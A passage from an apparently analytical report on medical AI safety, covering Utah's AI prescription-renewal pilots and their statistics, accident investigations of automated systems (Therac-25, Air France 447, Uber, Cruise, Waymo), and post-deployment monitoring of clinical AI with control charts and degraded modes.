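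Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the system to approve more requests, given how many escalations were overcautious. The reduction in doctors' work may not justify the added risk. Suppose the tuned system approved half of the requests it now escalates needlessly and only one in 20 of those it rightly escalates. For every 100 requests, doctors would have about five fewer to review, and one that needed a doctor's review would be approved without it. The state's office has so far favored caution, and calls overcaution welcome in a new system. After any tuning, the five-month results would also describe an older version, so the count of 250 patients should start again.

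### What a clean record can prove

About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said in a status note, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that neither Doctronic nor the public had told it of any serious safety incident. Doctronic rated its disagreements with reviewers as minor-to-moderate risk at most. An outside security test found potential vulnerabilities to deliberate misuse, though the office considers harm to typical users unlikely.

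Suppose the first phase ends with no serious harm in 250 cases. If the true rate of serious harm is *p*, the chance of a clean record in *n* independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives the highest rate that the record leaves plausible, which is roughly:

p = 3/n

For 250 cases, the limit is 1.2 percent, or about 1 in 83. If the second phase is also clean, the limit for all 1,250 cases is about 1 in 400. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean cases, 24 times as many as the two phases combined.

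Even these limits favor the AI, because a doctor reviews its decisions before they reach patients throughout the first phase. A clean record is therefore evidence about the AI and the doctor together, and can't show what would have happened without the doctor. To find that out, the state would need to count the renewals that would have caused serious harm if reviewers hadn't stopped them.

The overall limit is also a poor guide to the risk of the most dangerous drugs. If 10 of the 250 patients take a blood thinner and none comes to harm, the rate of harm from blood thinners could still be as high as 26 percent. Doctronic's other co-founder, Matt Pavelle, says that many users return almost at once for a second or third prescription, so 250 patients may produce many more than 250 renewals. But renewals for one person share the same medical history and the same gaps in it, so they are weaker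 evidence than the same number of renewals for different people.

### One renewal in ten

In the third phase, the AI's renewals go straight to the pharmacy and doctors see only a sample. If they review a share *s* of all renewals at random, the chance that the sample includes at least one of *k* faulty renewals is:

1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

With a 10 percent sample, 29 faulty renewals have to occur before there is a 95 percent chance that a doctor has looked at one. With a 5 percent sample, which the agreement also allows, the number is 59. If reviewers miss 30 percent of the errors they look at, as in the earlier escalation example, it takes 42 and 85 faulty renewals, respectively, to reach a 95 percent chance that a doctor has recognized a fault.

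If the service issues 1,000 renewals a month and one a month is dangerous, it would take about 29 months to reach 29 faulty renewals, which is longer than the pilot can last even with its extension. A monthly review of 10 percent of renewals may also come too late for the affected patient, who could have finished a 30-day supply by then. Sampling is a reasonable way to estimate the rate of common errors, but it offers hardly any protection against a rare and serious one.

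The same number of reviews could cover many more of the dangerous renewals if doctors concentrated on risky drugs. Suppose blood thinners make up 50 of the 1,000 monthly renewals but half of the dangerous errors. Doctors could spend 50 of their 100 reviews on all the blood thinners and the other 50 on a random sample of the rest. A dangerous renewal would then have about a 53 percent chance of review instead of 10 percent, and doctors would have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one after four such renewals rather than 29. Reviewing the blood thinners before release would be even better.

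Doctronic also plans to have a language model check every conversation, including those for renewals the doctors don't see. But a model that reads only the conversation can't detect a hospital stay that the patient didn't mention.

### Missed problems and missed pills

In a letter of April 20, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. Its members, most of them doctors, wrote that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the dose, side effects and interactions, and that without this reassessment patients may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. They also objected that they had learned of the program only after it went live. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the Board's chair, Alan Smith, said he and his colleagues found out from the news. The parties had signed the agreement in October,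 so the state had time to consult the Board before the launch.

The next day, the state refused to halt the pilot. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a doctor was still approving every renewal, that several medical professionals had vetted the plan before launch, and that the state could cancel the pilot at any time. They invited the Board to review the data and future proposals. The doctor's approval of every renewal is a good answer to the demand for an immediate halt, but it doesn't answer the Board's main objection, which applies fully once doctors stop approving renewals in advance.

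The Board may also be comparing the AI with an ideal doctor. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy points out that covering clinicians often approve refills from a queue with little individual review, and that telehealth companies renew long-term drugs for patients whose earlier records they can't see. The office also concedes that a patient's history matters most in long-term illness, which is the pilot's whole purpose. Nobody has published the error rate of ordinary renewals alongside the AI's. The state could measure it by mixing unlabeled renewals from human clinicians into the reviewers' queue.

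Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, backed the suspension and warned that busy doctors could rubber-stamp the AI's decisions. The early results are some evidence against this, since reviewers questioned 9 percent of the recommended renewals. But they were reviewing a closely watched pilot, and may become less careful as the volume grows. Public Citizen also objected that the evidence for such systems comes largely from simulations and companies' own studies. Doctronic's application relied on one such company study, in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2 percent of 500 urgent-care visits. Company staff co-wrote the study, and urgent care mostly deals with new complaints, so the result is weak evidence of whether the AI can judge if a patient should stay on a drug for another three months.

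The American College of Physicians (2026) objected to using agreement rates as proof of safety. It wants independent, peer-reviewed evidence on missed problems, wrong approvals and wrong refusals before any renewal goes out without a doctor's approval. The state could gather most of this evidence without letting the AI act, by running a longer first phase with more patients and with outside reviewers who don't see the AI's recommendation. This would slow the pilot somewhat, but no patient would face an unreviewed decision.

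The argument for moving quickly is that people are harmed when they go without their drugs. Doctronic, quoted by Medical Economics (2026), gives the example of a patient with high blood pressure whose pills run out three weeks before the earliest available appointment. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy cites an estimate that about 22 percent of adults in the state have no primary care provider. New patients may wait weeks or months. The shortage could get worse. A strategy officer at Intermountain Health, a large hospital system, expects up to 40 percent of today's providers to retire by 2035, according to KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026).

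The state and the company also cite an estimate that missed medication is linked to 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. That number includes people who forget their pills, can't afford them or stop because of side effects. Pavelle attributes about 30 percent of the problem to friction in getting a prescription, but he counts cost as friction, and faster renewals don't make the drug cheaper.

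The earlier statin figures give a rough idea of how safe the service would need to be. Among older people without cardiovascular disease, a month without the drug might mean one extra cardiovascular event for every 1,400 people. If every user would otherwise have gone a month without a statin, the service would break even if it seriously harmed 1 in 1,400. If only one user in ten would have gone without, the break-even rate falls to 1 in 14,000, and showing that the service was safer than that would take about 42,000 cases without serious harm. The benefit could be larger for other drugs, and the estimated benefit for statins may be too high. The share of users who would otherwise have missed their pills matters as much as the AI's error rate, and Utah has not yet measured that share. The state's status note describes the evidence of benefit so far as anecdotal and leaves most outcome measures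 to later phases.

### What the state changed

The state kept the pilot going but tightened its terms. In its memo of May 6, the AI office proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, and applying the same reasoning to similar drugs. It proposed new rules for several others:

| Drug | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
| Apixaban, rivaroxaban, clopidogrel (prevent blood clots) | Questions about bleeding, interacting drugs and surgery before each refill, with a doctor for any "yes"; current blood tests on file; a doctor's visit at about 90 days |
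| Prednisone and other steroids | No automatic renewal of short courses; a visit at 60 days and then quarterly for long-term prednisone |
| Chlorthalidone (lowers blood pressure by removing water and salt) | A blood test on file within 30 days of the first refill; a visit at 90 days |

These hard limits are useful because most of them depend on a test result or a visit that a simple program can verify. They also have gaps. The bleeding questions don't cover ticagrelor, which is on the list and also prevents clots. The blood test requirement for chlorthalidone doesn't apply to furosemide or hydrochlorothiazide, which can disturb the body's salts in much the same way.

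The office also considered requiring access to a full health record for renewal, but rejected this for fear of shutting out people without a regular doctor. Under the softer rule it recommended, Doctronic must encourage each patient to share their record or take a free telehealth appointment, and must record the reason if they refuse. A patient who refuses both can still get the renewal. The office argued that the list already leaves out the drugs for which a record matters most, yet in the same memo it demanded blood tests for drugs still on it. A compromise would be to require the record, or a recent test, for any drug whose safe use depends on one, and keep the softer rule for antihistamines and vitamins.

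The slides for the Board list one drug as removed, presumably flecainide, along with outside validation of the reported data and clearer liability terms. HealthDay (2026) reports that two drugs were removed but doesn't name them.

### Acne creams and a second renewal service

On October 5, 2026, the state announced three more pilots. Nolla Health uses AI to treat acne, August AI uses it to renew prescriptions, and Expect Fitness offers physical therapy rather than drugs.

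| | Doctronic | Nolla | August AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the AI may do | Renew | Start and renew | Renew |
| Drugs | About 190 | Eight, for use on the skin | About 148 |
| Review before release | First 250 patients | First 100 patients | First phase |
| Review of every case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 400 patients | Later phases |
| Final sample | 5–10% a month | At least 10% a month | – |

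Nolla's app takes images of the face from five angles, scores the acne and chooses a treatment. It makes a bigger decision than Doctronic's AI, since no clinician has already prescribed the drug to the patient. But a wrong choice is much less dangerous, because the most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. Nolla could therefore move through its phases faster than a service that renews prescriptions for blood thinners, and its thresholds are lower.

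It also sets a pass mark, which the Doctronic agreement lacks. Doctronic must report its agreement rate but doesn't have to reach a particular rate to advance. Nolla must reach at least 95 percent agreement with reviewing doctors and catch every "hard stop", a patient who doesn't qualify for the drug, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). Doctronic's 91 percent rate would miss the 95 percent threshold and its 97 percent rate would meet it, so the result would depend on how second opinions are counted.

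With only 100 patients, the 95 percent test is rather imprecise. If each patient counts as one independent case, a system with a true agreement rate of 91 percent would pass about one time in ten, and one with a true rate of exactly 95 percent would fail almost four times in ten. How strict the rule on hard stops is depends on how many unqualified patients happen to apply. If only five apply and the app stops them all, its true miss rate could still be as high as 45 percent. Nolla could make this test far more demanding by adding a few hundred simulated patients who should be refused.

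The new pilots also give doctors outside the companies a larger role. Nolla met with the licensing board before the state approved its pilot, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews.

August AI's pilot is the most similar to Doctronic's. It accepts only stable adults, checks requests against Surescripts, and screens for suicidal thoughts, a sensible step for any service that renews antidepressants. Stevens (2026), in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, reports that the pilot's drug list is ranked by risk, which would make it easy to review the most dangerous renewals first. The company needs written approval from regulators before it can reduce human oversight. Because the two services do nearly the same job, the state could send both the same test requests and have the outside evaluators judge the answers without knowing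 which company's AI produced them.

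## Accident investigations: radiation therapy, aircraft and driverless cars

Accident investigators trace a single failure from the first wrong signal, through the fallback, to the injury, sometimes to a hundredth of a second. They can establish what an operator saw on her screen, how long she had to respond, and whether the person or device that was supposed to take over could have done so in time. Neither Utah's review of individual AI decisions nor a clinical trial's comparison of totals provides this kind of account, and a trial of 10,000 patients might not include such a failure.

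Accident investigators look only at cases that went wrong, so they seldom know how often the same hand-over succeeded and can't give a failure rate. A habit that was harmless thousands of times can also look reckless in hindsight. The evidence depends on who gathers it, too. Some accounts come from the company whose machine failed, while others come from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which is independent and doesn't assign blame. By law, the NTSB's accident reports can't be used in lawsuits for damages.

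The five cases below are evidence about how fallbacks fail. None involved an AI system that chose a drug dose, so they don't show how often dosing systems fail.

### Therac-25: an overdose that looked like an underdose

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company, built the Therac-25 to treat tumors with either electrons or X-rays. Hospitals installed 11 of them, and between June 1985 and January 1987 the machines gave six patients massive overdoses. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs what happened from lawsuits and government files.

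X-ray treatment needed a beam about 100 times as strong as electron treatment did, because a metal filter absorbed most of the beam. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path. On the earlier Therac-20, separate circuits and mechanical interlocks prevented the beam from turning on when the setup was unsafe. AECL left most of that job to software in the Therac-25.

In March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray, noticed the mistake and changed it to "e" for electron. The software was setting magnets, which took about eight seconds, and did not register the change, so the machine combined the turntable position for electrons with beam settings for X-rays. The patient was supposed to get 180 rads. Later simulations suggested he got 16,500 to 25,000, roughly 90 to 140 times as much, in less than a second.

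The operator, who sat outside the shielded treatment room, was the fallback. Her screen showed "Malfunction 54", a low-priority pause, and a reading of 6 units delivered out of 202. The radiation had overwhelmed the sensors, so an enormous dose registered as a tiny one. The sheet attached to the machine explained the code only as a "dose input 2" error. The video monitor was unplugged that day and the intercom was broken. The patient, who died five months later, was getting up to find help when she pressed "P" for "proceed" and the machine gave him a second dose.

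Operators routinely pressed "P". A therapist at another clinic reported about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. A clinic with only 10 harmless pauses a day would see 2,500 in a working year, and its staff would grow more used to pressing the key each time. One operator testified that her training had left her believing an overdose was virtually impossible.

AECL's early repairs didn't solve the problem. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, its engineers couldn't reproduce the fault but suspected a switch, modified it, and claimed that the machine was now at least 100,000 times safer. When a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed unexplained burns that winter, the hospital's physicist relied on this figure to rule out the machine as the cause. Canada's radiation regulator had asked AECL to make dose-rate faults end the treatment, which would have removed the option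 to press "P", but AECL only reduced the number of permitted retries from five to three. Making the change the regulator requested might have prevented the Tyler patient's second dose.

A second Tyler patient received a fatal overdose three weeks after the first. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked with the operator until they could trigger the fault by typing quickly. A different bug caused another fatal overdose in Yakima in January 1987. A counter returned to zero on every 256th pass through one part of the program, and at zero the software skipped its check of the turntable. The final repairs included a separate circuit that cut off the beam after one excessive pulse, hardware to check the turntable, and readable error messages. The operator also had to re-enter the whole treatment after any fault in the dose measurement.

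The best evidence for hard limits in this case comes from the older machine, the Therac-20, which contained the same bug that caused the Tyler overdoses. When students in Chicago edited treatments in unusual ways, the machine blew fuses and tripped breakers, and nobody was hurt. Comparing two machines with the same software error but different hardware is close to a controlled experiment. Leveson notes in *Medical Devices* that nobody officially investigated the accidents, so only partial information exists on how the manufacturer, AECL, developed and tested the software.

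### Air France 447: enough time, but no understanding

On June 1, 2009, an Airbus A330 was crossing the Atlantic at 35,000 feet when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure its airspeed. The readings no longer agreed, so the autopilot disconnected and the flight controls switched to a mode with fewer automatic protections. Disconnecting the autopilot was reasonable because the airspeed data was no longer reliable.

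The fallback was two copilots, because the captain had left the cockpit shortly before (AIN, *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report*, 2012). They now had to fly by hand at high altitude without reliable airspeed readings. France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, found in its *Final Report* (2012) that they never connected the loss of airspeed readings with the procedure for it, and that their control inputs destabilized the aircraft. The aircraft stalled: its wings no longer produced enough lift. It went from cruising flight to the ocean within four and a half minutes, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. All 228 people on board died.

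The BEA, quoted in the magazine Flying, described a crew that was "completely surprised" and eventually suffered "the total loss of cognitive control of the situation". The warnings added to the confusion. Like the sensors in Tyler, the stall warning was most misleading when the danger was greatest. It stopped when the measured airspeed became too low for the computers to accept, and could start again when a pilot correctly lowered the nose.

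The BEA recommended better initial and recurrent training for airline crews, but training was only part of the problem. AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* adds that Airbus and Air France already knew the probes could ice up and had begun modifying them, but had not yet modified those on this aircraft. The European regulator had recognized how serious such events were but decided not to make the change mandatory. Better probes would have made the hand-over to the crew less likely, which is usually safer than expecting people to handle it well.

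### Tempe: a safety driver as the only fallback

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its own driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The fullest account is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Fortune (2019) quotes the investigators' finding that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". Smart Cities Dive reports that the system recognized an imminent collision only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed it not to brake hard if braking could no longer prevent the collision. The company had also switched off Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking, so the safety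 driver was the only fallback.

A simple calculation shows how much time she needed. The car was going 45 miles an hour, or about 20 meters per second. If a driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then slows by 7 meters per second every second, the car stops in:

20 × 1.5 + 20² / (2 × 7) = about 59 meters

That is three seconds of travel. When the system first detected the woman, the car was over 100 meters away, so an attentive driver could probably have stopped. The NTSB also concluded that an attentive driver would likely have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. But the driver was looking down toward her cell phone and looked up only about a second before impact, when the car was 20 meters away.

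The NTSB gave the safety driver's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's weak safety culture as a contributing factor. It also described prolonged distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, which agrees with the experiments on vigilance. Uber had given one person a long and usually uneventful task, with too little to keep her attention on it. Arizona prosecutors brought no criminal case against the company, but in 2020 they charged the driver, who was the system's human fallback, with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

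Uber re-enabled Volvo's emergency braking during tests, which restored a protection that didn't depend on the driver or on Uber's software. Uber also told investigators that its new software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. This is weaker evidence of safety, because the engineers already knew the details of the crash when they tested the software against it.

### Cruise: harm on the way to a safe state

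Engineers of driverless cars call a safe state a *minimal risk condition*, meaning a stable, stopped condition that a vehicle enters to reduce the risk of a crash. The term comes from SAE J3016, an industry standard that defines levels of driving automation. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that despite its name, the condition doesn't have to be the least risky one available.

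On October 2, 2023, a car driven by a human in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked hard, struck her at about 19 miles an hour, ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later, it started moving again and dragged her about 20 feet toward the side of the road.

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the software chose between staying put and pulling over according to the type of collision. It misclassified this collision as a side impact and, as programmed, tried to get out of traffic. A wheel then slipped against the trapped woman, which triggered another safety mode and ended the maneuver. Otherwise, the taxi might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

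The fallback was a remote assistance team in Arizona. Its staff had video and audio within five seconds, but by then the taxi was already pulling over. A bystander called the emergency services, and Koopman found no sign that anyone at Cruise or its contractors did.

Cruise recalled 950 driving systems and changed the software so that a taxi would stay still after a collision like this one. It estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. If 950 cars each drove 100 miles a day, that would mean one such collision about every three and a half months to three years.

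Koopman makes a broader recommendation, that after any collision a car should wait briefly for remote assistance before moving. This would block traffic, which San Francisco officials had already criticized Cruise for doing. The wait still seems worthwhile, since checking whether someone is under the car matters more than avoiding a few minutes of congestion. California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks after the crash. State officials said the company hadn't told them about the dragging, and the company also left it out of its first written report to federal regulators.

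Most of this evidence comes from investigations that Cruise commissioned. Smith (2024) notes that the law firm behind the main report has both Cruise and its owner, General Motors, as clients, and that the report contains almost nothing about dealings between the two companies. Koopman advises readers to assume that the material presents Cruise as favorably as possible. The details that damage the company, such as the twentieth of a second, are therefore among the more believable.

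### San Francisco: hundreds of questions at once

On December 20, 2025, a power failure turned off traffic lights across San Francisco. The outage affected 130,000 customers at its peak, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Driverless taxis run by Waymo, a subsidiary of Alphabet, stopped in the middle of streets with hazard lights flashing.

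The cars' software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes asks a remote worker to confirm that the car can proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day. But so many cars requested confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and some waited in traffic for an answer. Each request may have been sensible on its own, but the fallback failed because one event triggered requests across a large part of the fleet.

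Other conditions probably made the backlog worse. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage also disabled cellular networks, so it interfered with replies to the requests it had caused. A commentary at Stanford's Center for Internet and Society observed that some stalled taxis were blocking others. Workers who handle each car separately may not see which one has to move first.

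Waymo paused its service, had the cars park, and brought them back to its depots in waves. It is now giving the cars information about regional outages so they can cross dark intersections more decisively. This should help if the information resolves the cars' uncertainty. If they are just as uncertain but send fewer requests, the backlog will shrink but more wrong decisions may go unchecked. Waymo's account, a company blog post, gives no figures for the number of requests, the waiting times or how often a worker changed the car's plan. If workers almost always confirmed the plan, most of the requests were unnecessary.

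### What carries over to drug doses

With norepinephrine, even a quick hand-over can come too late. Suppose the controller fails and its alarm sounds after 10 seconds. A nurse takes 45 seconds to reach the bed, a minute to understand the problem and 30 seconds to correct it. The total is almost two and a half minutes, longer than the drug keeps working. The nurse would be too late even if she did everything right after the alarm, like a driver in Tempe who waited for the system to recognize the danger. The back-up pump therefore has to take over without her. This doesn't apply to a routine statin renewal, which can wait for days.

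Air France 447 shows why it isn't enough to measure only how much time people have to take over. The crew had minutes, but an earlier alarm would have done little for pilots who didn't understand what the aircraft was doing. A dosing system that hands over control should show its last reliable reading, the current rate and which functions have stopped, rather than just "controller off". Calling for help may not be enough either. The copilots called the captain, who was back in the cockpit about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, but the crew never recovered from the stall. A nurse may start with even less information than the pilots, because she may be caring for other patients and not watching the pump when it fails.

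The Cruise crash has a close parallel in a controller that loses its blood pressure signal. A flat line can mean that the sensor has come loose or that the patient's heart has stopped. Keeping the pump at its last rate is reasonable if the sensor is loose, but a cardiac arrest needs immediate treatment. The controller shouldn't rely on the pressure signal alone if a heart monitor could help tell the two apart. Koopman's advice to stay still and ask works better for cars than for pumps, because the taxi could have stayed stopped without dragging anyone, while a pump has no equivalent of standing still.

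A backlog like Waymo's could happen in any hospital where many AI systems escalate to the same few people. If the laboratory's computer goes down, every vancomycin request will lack a recent kidney test, and a well-designed system will escalate all of them. Suppose 30 requests arrive each minute and the staff can answer 10. After half an hour, 600 are waiting, and a new request will take an hour to reach the front. Calculations that treat escalations as independent events don't account for this, and pilot studies won't reveal it if no outage occurs. Hospitals have an advantage because drug requests differ in urgency and software can sort them. A routine renewal can wait until the next day so that a pharmacist sees the intravenous antibiotics first. Staffing for such surges belongs in contingency planning.

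The Therac-25 accidents suggest two rules for warnings. First, a measurement beyond a sensor's range should never appear as an ordinary number. Many home glucose meters follow this rule by showing "HI" when blood sugar is too high to measure. Second, after a fault that leaves the delivered dose in doubt, the machine should not be able to continue until someone has checked the patient. This second rule could prevent more harm with a drug infusion than it could have in Tyler, where the first radiation overdose was over in less than a second. An infusion pump may deliver an overdose over many minutes, so a clear alarm near the start could stop most of it. The alarm may also matter more because a sedated patient in intensive care can't tell anyone that something is wrong, whereas the man in Tyler could get off the table and pound on the door.

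## Monitoring after release and plans for when the system is down

A dosing system that passes its tests and trials can still get worse as patients, drugs and hospital routines change. Someone has to notice, decide what to do, and find the staff to do it. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review which found that only 9 percent of AI health tools registered with the FDA had a plan for monitoring after release.

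### Early signals and late ones

A hospital can follow some signals within minutes, but it may not learn about harm for months.

| Signal | When the hospital knows | What a change could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs missing or out of range | Minutes | A broken laboratory link, or a new kind of patient |
| Delay before a clinician responds | Minutes to hours | Too few reviewers |
| Distribution of recommended doses | A day | A faulty update, or sicker patients |
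| Escalation rate | A day | Unfamiliar cases, or a changed threshold |
| Override rate | Days to a week | Worse advice, or new staff |
| Drug levels in the blood | Days | Wrong doses |
| Injury, hospital admission, death | Weeks to months | Wrong doses, or something unrelated |

The early signals are useful mainly because people can use them without knowing the right answer. *TRIAGE*, which covers the evaluation of clinical AI, recommends combining them with periodic checks on newly collected cases and tracking groups of patients separately. Suppose an update doubles the dose for patients with kidney failure, who are 5 percent of patients and had been getting average doses. The hospital's average dose would rise by only 5 percent, which nobody would notice.

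AI agents need more detailed logs. *AGENTSAFE* (Khan, Joyce and Habiba, 2025) proposes recording an agent's goals, intended tool calls, confidence and results, and comparing them with its authorized task. If an agent that should summarize one patient's chart starts searching the whole database, the software stops it and flags it for review. The design also logs every human approval or refusal, so a hospital could calculate its escalation and override rates from the same logs.

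Harm matters most, but it is hard to interpret even once it is known, because clinicians act on the system's warnings, which can make a successful model look like a failing one. Suppose a model warns that 100 patients are about to suffer a collapse in blood pressure, and 40 of them would do so without help. Nurses step in, and only 10 patients collapse. Judged by outcomes, the model's warnings were right 10 percent of the time instead of 40. If the developer retrains the model on those outcomes, it may learn that such patients are safe. In *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) call actions like the nurses' "confounding medical interventions".

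*Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) makes the developer responsible for technical drift and stability, and the organization that adopts the tool responsible for safety in daily use. It considers complaints and reports of serious events not enough on their own. This split makes sense, but the developer may never learn what happened to the patients, and the hospital may not know that the model has changed.

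### What happened to Epic's sepsis model

In 2018, Epic, a maker of electronic health records, released a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an outside evaluation of 38,455 hospitalizations, in which the model missed two thirds of sepsis cases and about 88 percent of its alerts were false. Clinicians hadn't noticed this in routine use because they see alerts one patient at a time.

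Epic's sepsis model did better in the company's own tests than in outside evaluations. Such models are often measured by the chance that a random patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a random patient without it; guessing would give 50 percent. Epic reported 76 to 83 percent, while *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* puts the pooled outside result at 65 percent. The gap isn't necessarily drift, because the model may never have worked as well at other hospitals.

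The pandemic brought a distribution shift. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's alerts in the three weeks before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The share of patients with an alert each day rose from 9 to 21 percent. Total alerts rose 43 percent, from 953 to 1,363 a day, even though the hospitals had 35 percent fewer patients. The University of Michigan switched the alerts off three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 hospitalization, when nurses reported that there were too many.

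A shift can make a system unsuitable without making its predictions any worse. The study didn't measure accuracy, and the alerts may have been right, since hospitals had canceled elective surgery and the remaining patients were sicker. But hospitals had generally designed their response to the alerts for bacterial sepsis, and that response may not have suited patients with a virus.

Slower changes are harder to spot. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* tested a sepsis model trained on intensive care records from 2008–2010 on patients from 2017–2019. In a group of 100 patients, 11 of them with sepsis, the model would miss one more case and raise seven more false alarms. Because that decline was spread over most of a decade, it would hardly show in any one month.

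Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust to their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, with the old version running silently alongside. The new version scored 82 to 92 percent on the same measure, and the old one 65 to 84. But when the new version was set to catch 60 percent of sepsis cases, 74 to 87 percent of its alerts were still false. The threshold needed to catch that share ranged from 14 to 37 out of 100 between sites, so no hospital should copy another's. As of August 2025, more than 100 organizations still used the first version, years after its poor evaluation results.

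### A control chart for overrides

Every rate varies from week to week by chance. Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, recommend *control charts*, which hospitals already use for other kinds of quality control. A control chart plots a number over time and raises an alarm when it crosses a line that chance alone would rarely reach. If clinicians normally override a share *p* of recommendations, and the system makes *n* a week, a common choice is three standard deviations above normal:

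alarm line = p + 3√(p(1 − p)/n)

With a normal override rate of 9 percent and 400 cases a week, one standard deviation is 1.43 percentage points. The chart's alarm line, three standard deviations above the normal rate, is at about 13.3 percent, or 54 overrides a week. If the true rate rises to 15 percent, the chart gives an alarm in about five weeks out of six, so the hospital will probably know within a week or two. If the rate stays at 9 percent, the chart gives a false alarm about once in ten years.

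With 40 cases a week, the line is at about 22.6 percent, and the same rise to 15 percent crosses it in only about one week in 15. A small ward could work with a worse system for months before the alarm. It can do better with a cumulative sum, or CUSUM, one of the methods that Feng and colleagues describe. The ward keeps a running total:

new total = old total + overrides this week − 4.8

The 4.8 is 12 percent of 40 cases, and 12 percent is halfway between the normal rate and the rate the ward wants to detect. If the total falls below zero, it restarts at zero. The total tends to shrink in normal weeks, but it grows by 1.2 a week on average when the override rate is 15 percent. With an alarm at 8, the ward would typically detect the rise in seven or eight weeks, about twice as fast.

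A hospital also has to limit how many charts it keeps, because too many false alarms lead to alert fatigue. Fifty charts like the first one would produce about five false alarms a year.

An unusually low override rate deserves attention too. For 400 cases, the lower line is at about 4.7 percent. A fall below it could mean that the advice has improved or that tired reviewers are approving everything, and the rate alone isn't enough to tell which. Feng and colleagues recommend separating changes in the patients from changes in the relationship between patients and outcomes. If more older patients arrive, staff may only need to check that the model handles them well. If a new guideline changes the right dose for the same patient, the model will be wrong until someone updates it.

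The choice of what to plot can matter as much as the statistics. Wong and colleagues' weekly figures for the 24 hospitals allow a rough test. If a warning line had been set from the eight weeks before the first COVID-19 cases, the share of patients with an alert would have crossed it in the second week of the outbreak. The number of alerts would have crossed its own line only in the fourth week, because the falling number of patients hid the rise in the share. Michigan's nurses complained at about that time, presumably because they noticed the number of alerts rather than the share. Eight weeks is a short baseline, and a single hospital would have had noisier data, but a chart of the share might have given a week or two of extra warning.

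No control chart will detect an error that happens once in 10,000 doses. For severe errors, a single case should start an investigation.

### After the alarm

An alarm signals that something has changed, but finding the cause can take days. Meanwhile, the hospital can reduce what the system is allowed to do. Engineers call this a *degraded mode*.

| Response | When it fits | When it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
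| Restrict the system to low-risk tasks | The fault affects one drug or group | Nobody knows how far the fault extends |
| Return to the previous version (*rollback*) | The trouble began with an update | The patients or the guidelines changed |
| Require approval of every case | The advice is still mostly sound | Reviewers are too few or too slow |
| Shut the system off | Errors are dangerous or unexplained | No fallback is ready |

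Rolling back is the quickest repair for a bad update, if the hospital has kept the old version and it still works with the current drug database. Rolling back doesn't undo what the bad version did. If that version renewed 1,000 prescriptions a day for five weeks, 35,000 patients may have a faulty prescription at home, and someone has to work out which of them to call first.

Shutting off an agent can leave a prescription change half done, so the off switch should block new tasks and give staff a list of the unfinished ones. In closed-loop dosing, the switch should turn off the automatic adjustment without stopping the drug, unless the drug is the problem.

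Who may stop an AI system depends on how fast harm can develop. A nurse at the bedside should be able to take a norepinephrine pump off automatic control immediately, without asking permission. For a prescribing system, the pharmacist or doctor on duty should be able to restrict it or shut it off within minutes, including at night. Feng and colleagues propose permanent hospital units of clinicians, statisticians and computer staff to monitor AI systems. Such a unit is well suited to finding the cause of a failure and deciding when to restart the system, but if it meets only once a month, it can't be the first to respond.

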